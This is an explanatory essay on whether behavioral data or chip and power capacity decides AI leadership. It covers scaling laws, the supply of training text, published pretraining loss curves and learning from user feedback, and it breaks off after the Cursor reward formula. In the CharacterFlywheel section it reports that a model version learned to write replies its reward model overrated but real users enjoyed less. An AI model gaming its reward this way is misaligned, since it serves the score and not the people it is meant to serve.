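# Behavioral data versus manufacturing capacity as sources of AI advantage

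## What are the two sources of advantage, and who thinks each is decisive?

Artificial intelligence systems need data and computers to train on it. Since about 2018, analysts, investors and officials have disagreed over which will decide who leads the field. Some expect the leader to be whoever has the most behavioral data, along with the apps and devices that collect it. Others expect it to be whoever can make the most computer chips and supply the most electricity. A government that accepts the first view will guard and gather data, while one that accepts the second will restrict chip sales and build power plants.

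Behavioral data is a record of what people do with a product, such as their clicks, edits, ratings, conversations and purchases. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese technology, wrote in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) that phones in Chinese cities recorded their owners' bike-share trips, meal orders and appointments, while American companies mostly saw searches and liked pages. Interaction data is behavioral data from people's use of an AI system, such as when someone rejects a chatbot's answer and asks again.

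Platform reach is the number of people a company can offer an AI product to through services or devices those people already use. Facebook had 2.3 billion users in 2019, against 1.1 billion for the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Reach often brings data, but the amount varies a great deal. Sheehan noted that American companies had users all over the world but knew rather little about most of them.

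Manufacturing capacity means the ability to produce the physical inputs of AI, above all chips, memory, data centers and electricity. For example, Huawei plans to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR AI chips in 2026, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), a China specialist's testimony to a US House committee.

### What counts as an advantage, and whose it is

People who argue about "AI advantage" often mean different things by it. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, described three contests with China: building the best models, spreading AI through the world's markets, and using it for national security. A country can win one of these and lose another. As a warning, Buchanan cited the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War but Germany used far more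 effectively at the start of the Second. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, similarly distinguishes the best model from the most widely used one. On Osaji's reading, Chinese leaders think the dominant AI power may not own the strongest model, so they promote cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

It also matters whether a company or a country holds the data or chips. Facebook's data came mostly from people outside the United States. The Chinese state can requisition commercial data for military use, a power the US government lacks. The gap between company and country is wider for chips. Many of the most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, so American companies can own enormous numbers of chips made abroad. The capacity to make chips is much harder to buy than the chips themselves.

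### Where data, chips and power enter a model

Training a modern language model starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly tries to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. After each batch of guesses, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuations slightly more likely. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper by Buchanan for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as its example. OpenAI's engineers assembled almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They then trained a model with about 175 billion parameters, which kept high-performance computers busy for days. The data used at this stage is text, mostly from the open web, and behavioral data plays little part.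 Every adjustment takes calculation, which requires chips and the electricity to run them without pause.

Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When people do the scoring, records of how users rate and correct answers are an obvious source of training data. When a program does it, for instance by running code to see whether it works, the developer may not need data from users. Both methods use a lot of compute, the amount of calculation available for training and running models, because the model has to generate every attempt that is scored.

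Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The consulting firm BCG (2026) describes how a chatbot application passes a question to a model, which a cloud company hosts on specialized chips in a data center. Every answer uses chips and power. A company with many users gets data from them, but serving them can leave less compute for research and for its next model. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, a Chinese AI developer named Lin says that meeting daily demand already takes up the vast majority of the compute available, which leaves little for long-term work.

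### Data as oil

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, gave the data view its best-known form in the 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, in a sentence that includes the words "Data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia." The full sentence appears in an interview also titled *AI Superpowers* (Evdaimon, 2023). Lee repeated the comparison widely. Gao and Wu (2018), in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*, reported that Lee told a Chinese policy forum that data would be the country's most significant edge in developing AI.

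The book traced China's ambitions to May 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik Moment". Less than two months after the match, the central government published a plan to make China the world's center of AI innovation by 2030.

Lee's oil comparison rested on the view that the great discovery, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), had already happened, and that the task now was to apply it. Applying it takes data, computing power and engineers. His argument depends mostly on a claim summarized in Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review AI superpowers* (2020), that a handful of middling engineers with much more data will usually outdo a world-class expert with less. China had plenty of young engineers, and its people used mobile apps and mobile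 payments far more than Americans did. In a talk that Stanford Engineering reported, Lee pointed out that every click and sale generates data. Plus' *AI Superpowers* quotes Lee as saying that Chinese data was richer as well as more plentiful, because Chinese apps covered parts of life that apps elsewhere did not. According to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, Lee thought China could pass the United States in business AI in as little as two years.

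This claim was much narrower than the oil comparison suggests. It concerned AI in business, which is closer to having the widest use of AI than to having the best models. It also assumed that nobody would make another large discovery, though GPT-3 appeared two years after the book. Lee said at Stanford that "without big breakthroughs" the United States would find it hard to keep its lead, because everyone understood the existing methods reasonably well.

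The early critics objected to comparing data with oil, because barrels of oil are much alike and data is not so uniform. Sheehan compared data with labor instead, since workers' skills and mobility matter as much as their number. Sheehan then split data into five dimensions and judged the two countries on each.

| Dimension | What it covers | Who was ahead in 2019, in Sheehan's judgment |
|---|---|---|
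| Quantity | How many people the data describes | Neither: Chinese companies grew faster at home, American ones could draw on the whole world |
| Depth | How many sides of a person's life the records capture | China |
| Quality | Accuracy, and storage in a consistent digital form | United States |
| Diversity | Variety of languages, ethnicities and nationalities | United States |
| Access | Ability to obtain data from public spaces, for instance street cameras | China |

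Sheehan called these judgments relatively subjective, and they are, since the essay gives no measurements for most of them. The examples are more persuasive. A face-recognition program trained on a billion Chinese faces will be excellent at recognizing other Chinese faces but may struggle in Ethiopia or Norway.

Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, said in CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* that data is not "a general-purpose resource". *Messier than Oil*, a 2020 CSET paper, applied this objection to military AI. It concluded that data needs in that field depend on the particular environment, and that there is little ability to transfer commercial data or models to military uses. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a newsletter item on the paper, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would get little help on a battlefield from data that civilian cars had gathered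 on ordinary roads.

These replies refute the idea that one can add up each country's data and compare totals, but they don't fully refute Lee's narrower claim. CSET's researchers accepted that a country can have a real data advantage in a given application, and that the advantage goes to the country that first has data cleaned, labeled and prepared for training. A food-delivery service in Shanghai, for example, still benefits from detailed data on what people there order.

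### The turn to chips

Sheehan ended with a forecast that later events have supported. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, had learned from data it generated itself in simulation. If such methods proved widely useful, Sheehan wrote, data would become less valuable, and advanced chips or research talent would become more so.

Buchanan made the case for chips outright. *The AI Triad* (2020) summed up the field in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs the same year, Buchanan complained that policymakers focused on algorithms and on data, which everyone compared to oil, while treating compute as a boring commodity. Buchanan argued that because China did well in data and algorithms, other countries' leverage over it lay in compute. This argument combines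 two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that progress in AI depends on compute. The other is that a government can deny compute to a rival, which is far harder to do with data the rival collects at home.

Evidence for the first claim arrived the same year, when a team that included Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, published scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's quality from its size, data and compute. GPT-3 followed in May. Buchanan joined the White House in 2021 and worked on export controls, which are government limits on selling technology abroad. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Buchanan recalls that the administration cited nuclear weapons and codebreaking as well as powerful AI to justify the rules, and thinks the first two reasons alone are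 enough to support the policy.

Meanwhile, the data view persisted in Washington. In November 2021 Matt Pottinger and David Feith, two former officials of the first Trump administration, wrote in an article posted by CNAS (2021) that Washington had a "blind spot" about how central big data was to Beijing's ambitions. They worried that China was walling off its own data while absorbing everyone else's.

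Lee's case for Chinese success has shifted from behavioral data to cheap open-weight models. In the 2023 interview with Evdaimon, Lee still stood by the oil comparison and played down the chip controls, because a company could replace one high-end chip with several weaker ones for most tasks. Lee also conceded that new privacy law and regulation had ended the days when China's internet giants could do as they liked. By September 2026, in a Bloomberg interview that the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in 凤凰网's *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026), Lee's forecast did not mention behavioral data. Lee now expects Chinese companies to win on global coverage with cheap open-weight models, much as Google's Android spread to people who could not afford an iPhone. Lee's evidence is that the Chinese company DeepSeek gets nearly comparable results with perhaps 1 to 3 percent of its American competitors'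 compute. Lee's own company, 01.ai, has stopped trying to build leading models. *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it adapts other developers' open-weight models and wraps them in data software for businesses.

### The positions today

*The Data Crunch* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, makes a careful case for still putting data first. It grants that policymakers were right to concentrate on chips when chips were extremely scarce, but argues that scarcity may ease as Google's own chips and new American factories add supply. Meanwhile, it argues, the leading laboratories have used up much of the openly available text, and the valuable data that remains is proprietary, badly organized or tied up in copyright disputes. There is some reason to doubt that chip scarcity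 will ease, because demand is rising along with supply. BCG expects capital expenditure by the top American technology companies to pass $800 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. The data the foundation wants to unlock also belongs to the federal government, and little of it resembles the clicks and purchases that Lee had in mind.

The case for behavioral data now rests mainly on feedback. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, writes that a machine wears out with use, but additional data and usage often improve an AI system, so the company that owns it may see increasing returns. In what businesspeople call the data flywheel, more users provide more data, which improves the product, which attracts more users. Zeytoon-Nejad describes this feedback as a tendency of AI systems but does not measure its size, which we would need to know to judge the argument.

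Buchanan remains the clearest advocate for chips, though his view is more qualified than the 2020 essays might suggest. In the 2025 interview, he says compute helps most in the contest to build the best models. A lead in compute "buys us time", but it is no benefit to a country that wastes that time.

OpenAI has moved the oil comparison to electricity, writing in *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025) that "electrons are the new oil." It compared the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2024 with the 51 added in the United States, and asked for a national effort to build 100 gigawatts a year. OpenAI had a stake in this argument because it was planning data centers that would need several gigawatts. In its formal letter to the White House, OpenAI (2025) attributed the American lead more broadly to "chips, data, talent and energy" together.

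Others think no single input is decisive. Chan told Congress that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to artificial general intelligence, but that China is running several races at once, to make models efficient, to get them adopted, and to build AI into cars, robots and factories. Chan and Buchanan both think that compute helps most at the frontier and that a country can lead there and lose elsewhere. They disagree about where Washington should put its effort. Buchanan wants tighter controls sooner, while Chan wants most of the work to go into energy, open models and research at home.

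BCG takes the many-inputs view furthest and scores countries on six inputs: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. Its measures of compute and data illustrate how hard the comparison is. For compute, it counts gigawatts of data-center capacity and grades each country's access to the best chips. For data, it multiplies a score for the number of mobile-broadband subscriptions by a score for how affordable they are. BCG acknowledges that this leaves out the rules on using data and how easily data from different sources can be combined.

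## How much do models gain from more data and from more compute?

BCG had to score countries using rough proxies for data and compute. Researchers who train models can compare the two inputs far more precisely because they control both. To derive a scaling law, they train many small models with different amounts of text and compute, then fit a formula to the results.

They usually predict pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The researcher repeats this for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results.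 A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. A perfect predictor would score zero, but no model will reach that because people don't write perfectly predictable text.

### The Chinchilla balance

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The compute C for one run, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly

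C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), then about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss L with three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Part of the loss, E, remains however large the model and the training text become. A second part shrinks as the model grows and a third as the text grows, so a developer who increases only one is soon limited by the other. For any given amount of compute, C, the lowest loss came at about 20 tokens per parameter.

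DeepMind's result overturned existing practice. The 2020 scaling laws had implied that most extra compute should go to model size, and OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. At the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind recommended, the same compute would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. DeepMind checked its result by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on a broad exam of academic and professional subjects.

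Substituting D = 20N into the first formula gives C = 120N², which lets a developer calculate how much text a compute budget requires. A budget of 10²⁷ operations corresponds to a model with about 2.9 trillion parameters trained on 58 trillion tokens. Ten times the compute requires only about 3.2 times the text (the square root of ten), or 183 trillion tokens.

The returns diminish quickly. With Hoffmann's exponents, ten times the compute removes only about 30 percent of the loss above E. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted DeepMind's own data poorly. With their corrected constants, ten times the compute removes about a third, and the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter. Halving the loss above E takes about 90 times the compute with the original constants and about 50 times with the corrected ones.

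Leading developers no longer aim for 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues minimized the cost of training, but a company also pays for every answer, and answers cost more when the model uses more parameters. It can therefore make sense to train a smaller model on far more text, which takes extra compute in training but less for each answer. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3 (2024), with 8 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that frontier models use up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. They cite the compute used for reinforcement learning as another reason for the higher ratio.

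Parameter counts have also become harder to interpret, because many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Only that active fraction belongs in the compute formula. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov lowered an estimate of the best ratio of tokens to active parameters for such a model from 120 to 60. This is an outsider's guess, because the laboratories keep these ratios secret.

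### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for the poor quality of much of the web and for the extra value of training on good text several times. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

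At the Chinchilla balance of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would use about a fifth of the estimated stock of public human-written text. With the same compute, a model trained at 2,000 tokens per parameter would need ten times as many tokens, or about twice that stock.

| Compute for one run (operations) | Text needed at 20 tokens per parameter | Text needed at 2,000 tokens per parameter |
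|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion tokens | 183 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion tokens | 577 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁸ | 183 trillion tokens | 1,826 trillion tokens |

Companies began training small models on more data to reduce the number of chips needed to answer users, and this uses up the public text with much less computation. Training on 300 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but only a hundredth of that at 2,000 tokens per parameter.

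Today's training runs may still be small enough to stay within the limit. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN adds that this total includes reinforcement learning. Even at the extreme ratio, such a run needs less text than the central estimate of the stock. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may have taken more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

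A developer who runs short can train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models of up to 9 billion parameters to find out how much a repeated token is worth. Their formula converts repeated text into the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that four passes over a collection of text are worth about 3.7 collections of new text, or 93 percent as much as four new collections. By the same estimate, sixteen passes are worth about 10.6 collections and forty about 15.2, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16.4. They concluded that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text and that passes beyond about forty add almost nothing. Adding these gains to the 300 trillion tokens estimated by Villalobos and colleagues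 would count some of them twice, because that figure already includes the value of several passes.

### Choosing better text

Token counts weight all text equally, though some of it teaches a model much more than the rest. Patel and Han tried to measure how much of the progress since 2019 came from better text and how much from better ways of building models. They took open model recipes (architecture, training settings and so on) and text collections published in each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them at several levels of compute, up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, because models trained on different text have an advantage on different test texts, which makes their pretraining losses hard to compare. They repeated runs to reduce the noise.

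At the largest budget, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, so a model could reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent. Patel and Han found that simply adding the effects of text and recipe explained 88 percent of the variation in scores.

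Most of the twelvefold gain probably came from choosing better pages. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections such as Ultra-FineWeb drew on crawls of the whole web and used much more elaborate filters, such as programs trained to predict which pages will improve a model. The later collections are also far larger, but size probably explains little of the gain at this scale, because a run of 10¹⁹ operations at the Chinchilla balance reads only about 6 billion tokens, less than OpenWebText contains.

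The only behavioral data involved were Reddit upvotes, which were public. Neither the old collection nor the new one depended on private clicks, purchases or conversations, so a company with a billion users would have had no particular head start over a university laboratory with the web crawl and enough compute to test its filters. The experiment supports the claim that data matters greatly in pretraining, but not the idea that the owners of consumer apps control that data.

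Patel and Han caution that their result may not hold at larger scales. Their largest runs used ten million times less compute than a run of 10²⁶ operations. Small models have little capacity, so a developer must choose their training text carefully, while a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a developer must then repeat dozens of times, and Muennighoff's formula shows why that works badly. They also think their efficiency figure undervalues recipes, because experiments with tiny models can't detect one of the benefits. As models and computer clusters grew, training runs tended to become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on recipes went into removing such obstacles so that developers could use more compute at all.

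Patel and Han also left out synthetic data, which laboratories use widely. They write that if it can't extend the supply of data, the main source of pretraining gains will stall, because people are not producing another internet and a fixed collection can be refined only so much. They have no particular reason to expect this. They also cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much of the past improvement in text collections looks like work that automated researchers could do by training models on different mixtures and keeping the best. If Greenblatt is right, laboratories will increasingly use compute to improve their data.

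### The published loss curves

Evidence from full-size models was scarce until recently because laboratories kept their pretraining losses secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post arguing that developers should use loss as a shared safety measure. Pachocki accepted that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. The post calls the loss log-perplexity, another name for the average that Raschka describes. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training.

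According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's striking results in mathematics began with a model that scored about 0.76. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward.

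*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's points. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier pace, OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to get from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76. The multiple is uncertain, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives METR's range as four to ten. Even a fourfold speedup is surprising, because the Chinchilla formula implies that each further reduction in loss takes more data and compute than the last.

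One possible explanation is that OpenAI found much better methods, perhaps with help from its own AI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary one, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model known as Spud. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud as two years of research arriving together. On gw's account, OpenAI then had two years of accumulated improvements to apply and plenty of chips not yet used for pretraining, and the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left enough time for the larger runs that followed. gw is not certain of this but considers it the default explanation.

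The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledged that the code sample was small. Because the sample is code, a larger share of code in the training data would lower this loss more than the loss on other kinds of text. Raschka wants the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better text or training methods.

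Anthropic's figures, published on December 4, provide a check on gw's account because Anthropic had no comparable two-year gap to make up. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, released the company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to Pachocki. The two companies use different test texts and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

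The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 lists loss values for Anthropic's models in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.020 a year. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, reached 0.237. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model stood at 0.225 in November, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April. The rate has therefore roughly doubled at most, although 机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. Even the doubling is probably an overestimate, because it compares a model already released in April with one still unreleased in November.

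This fits gw's explanation fairly well. If a general breakthrough in pretraining had reached the whole industry in early 2026, Anthropic's loss should have fallen much faster as well. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI could have made a breakthrough of its own.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of anything done to a model after pretraining. Kaplan's main evidence for this is a set of models with nearly the same loss and very different abilities. Anthropic scored them on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the values that 机器之心 reports.

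| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 was a larger model that OpenAI did not train to reason at length before answering. Its lower loss put it 10 points above GPT-4o, but still 12 points below o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound."

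Reinforcement learning probably doesn't account for all 22 points. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that, within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and companies used more compute on each answer. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on one test, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. The gains seem to be largest on the kinds of task that developers train for, so a supply of good practice tasks has value that the Chinchilla formula does not capture.

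A one-time gain from reinforcement learning can also look like an acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suspects that each company sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, and that the later change looks like a new acceleration because Anthropic has since taken the lead.

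Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast open-weight reasoning models, whose loss anyone can measure, would improve if pretraining stopped improving. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. So roughly half of the recent progress would have continued through reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

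### Compute outside the final run

Together, these results make the size of a training run a poor guide to the resulting model's capability. McCandlish says that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in the future without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Both were arguing about regulation, since several American laws use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for their strictest rules and Anthropic wants a lower one. However, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of its rivals', so the change would inconvenience Anthropic itself.

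Both still think chips matter. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A developer may train hundreds of trial models to choose a text filter or a recipe setting, but the published compute total includes only the final run. Once someone has found an improvement, others may need little compute to use it. Patel and Han could reproduce six years of gains with small runs because the researchers behind those gains had published both their text and their recipes. OpenAI and Anthropic published their losses but not their recipes.

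## What can a model learn from its users?

Patel and Han got large gains from better text without using anyone's private data, but their experiments covered only pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks and a way to score the attempts, which most web pages don't supply. People who use a chatbot or a coding tool supply both, because each request is a task and what the user does next is a rough score. The claim that behavioral data makes better models depends largely on how much a developer can learn from those reactions.

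### What a log records

Some feedback is explicit, such as a thumbs-up or a written complaint. The rest is implicit, and developers have to infer it from what people do. Search engines learned to rank pages from users' clicks, but a chatbot's answer usually offers nothing to click. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) studies mouse movements and eye tracking as substitutes for clicks, though only mouse movements are easy to collect at scale today.

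Chatbot users leave a lot of feedback in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025). About 27 percent of messages opened a conversation and 40 percent made a new request. Another 26.5 percent tried the same request again with a correction, clarification or other comment, and 5 percent simply repeated it. Only 1.25 percent expressed satisfaction.

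All these signals are easy to record, but a developer can misread any of them.

| What the person does | The obvious reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a thumbs-up | The answer was correct and useful | The answer was pleasant to read |
| Accepts a code suggestion | The suggestion was right | It was short and harmless, and the person deleted it later |
| Edits the result | The edit fixes a mistake | The person changed their mind or prefers another style |
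| Asks again | The first answer failed | The person worded the question badly |
| Leaves | The answer failed | The answer settled the matter |

### From logged chats to a new version

Meta lets people on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger chat with invented AI characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used those chats to improve the model behind the characters. Meta built 15 versions on top of its Llama 3.1, and the public used the last eight.

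Meta's software first removes unsafe conversations and details that could identify someone. It then converts each remaining conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards conversations whose lists are nearly the same. Finally, it balances the sample, for example by limiting each character to 3 percent of the conversations.

Next, trained annotators read a conversation with two possible replies and choose the more engaging one. Meta uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply x a score r(x). When annotators preferred reply a to reply b, training reduces

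loss = −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss is 0.69 when the two replies have equal scores and 0.13 when the preferred reply scores two points higher. Meta also trained small models to predict how users would react, such as whether someone would write again within ten minutes.

The chat model writes several replies to each logged conversation, and the reward model scores them. The chat model first learns to imitate the best replies, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The last step is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new version or the current one and compares their behavior. Meta typically gave each group 10 percent of its traffic and measured for a week. It tracked engagement breadth (how regularly people engaged) and depth (how much they engaged when they did).

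Seven of the eight public versions raised both measures, by up to 8.8 percent for breadth and 19.4 percent for depth. These are large effects for randomized tests on real users, but they show greater use, not greater ability. A longer chat with a character may only mean that the character is more entertaining.

Users' reactions also played a smaller part than "flywheel" suggests. Nie and colleagues took their main score from the annotators because the reaction data was still noisy after heavy filtering. They tried five kinds of reaction, kept two, and used those only to help choose which replies the model should imitate.

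The users' larger contribution was fresh conversations. When Nie and colleagues trained the same model on chats with its latest version instead of older ones, depth rose by 10.6 percent and breadth by 1.6 percent. The annotators' judgments also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with the annotators on 72.5 percent of the September batch but only 57 percent of October's, when guessing would give 50 percent. An archive of old chats is therefore much less useful than its size suggests.

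The twelfth version failed in the live test, where depth fell by 2.9 percent. It had beaten its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time on the reward score based on user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent, but only 43.7 percent of the time on the score based on internal testers' chats. Training had led the model to write replies that the reward model overrated and real people did not enjoy. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

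### Learning from corrected code

Programmers give clearer feedback than people chatting for fun, because they need the code to work and will fix it if it doesn't. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used those fixes to train the autocomplete model in CodeBuddy, a coding tool from the Chinese company Tencent. Whenever the tool makes a suggestion, it stores the code just before and just after the cursor. It then tracks the code between those two blocks until the programmer moves on, and treats the final version as the answer the model should have given.

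The recorded code is often too long, because people keep typing long after they needed help. Another model cuts it down to the next logical step, and a checking program discards broken code, passwords and personal details. Dong and colleagues also included some examples where the right answer was to suggest nothing, about one for every ten others. Too many of these examples made the model overly cautious. The researchers then trained the model to predict the programmer's final code from the code around it.

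Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Outside users accepted 37.6 percent of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.0 percent for a version trained without this data. Among Tencent's developers, the share of all code that the model wrote rose only from 35.2 to 38.3 percent. The internal figures compare different months, and the team kept changing its methods throughout. Shortening suggestions so that a programmer could check them in seconds probably also raised acceptance.

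More than 10,000 Tencent developers used the tool each day and made about 273 requests each, or 2.7 million in total. Dong and colleagues trained on only 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2 percent of one day's requests. In a separate test on Python, the model's output matched reference code more closely as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, with some outliers and no sign of leveling off. Dong and colleagues conclude that wide deployment creates a "strategic moat". However, the data came from Tencent's own staff and the model also improved for people outside the company, so any company with several thousand programmers could collect something similar.

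Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, learns from acceptance itself. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward is

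0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25
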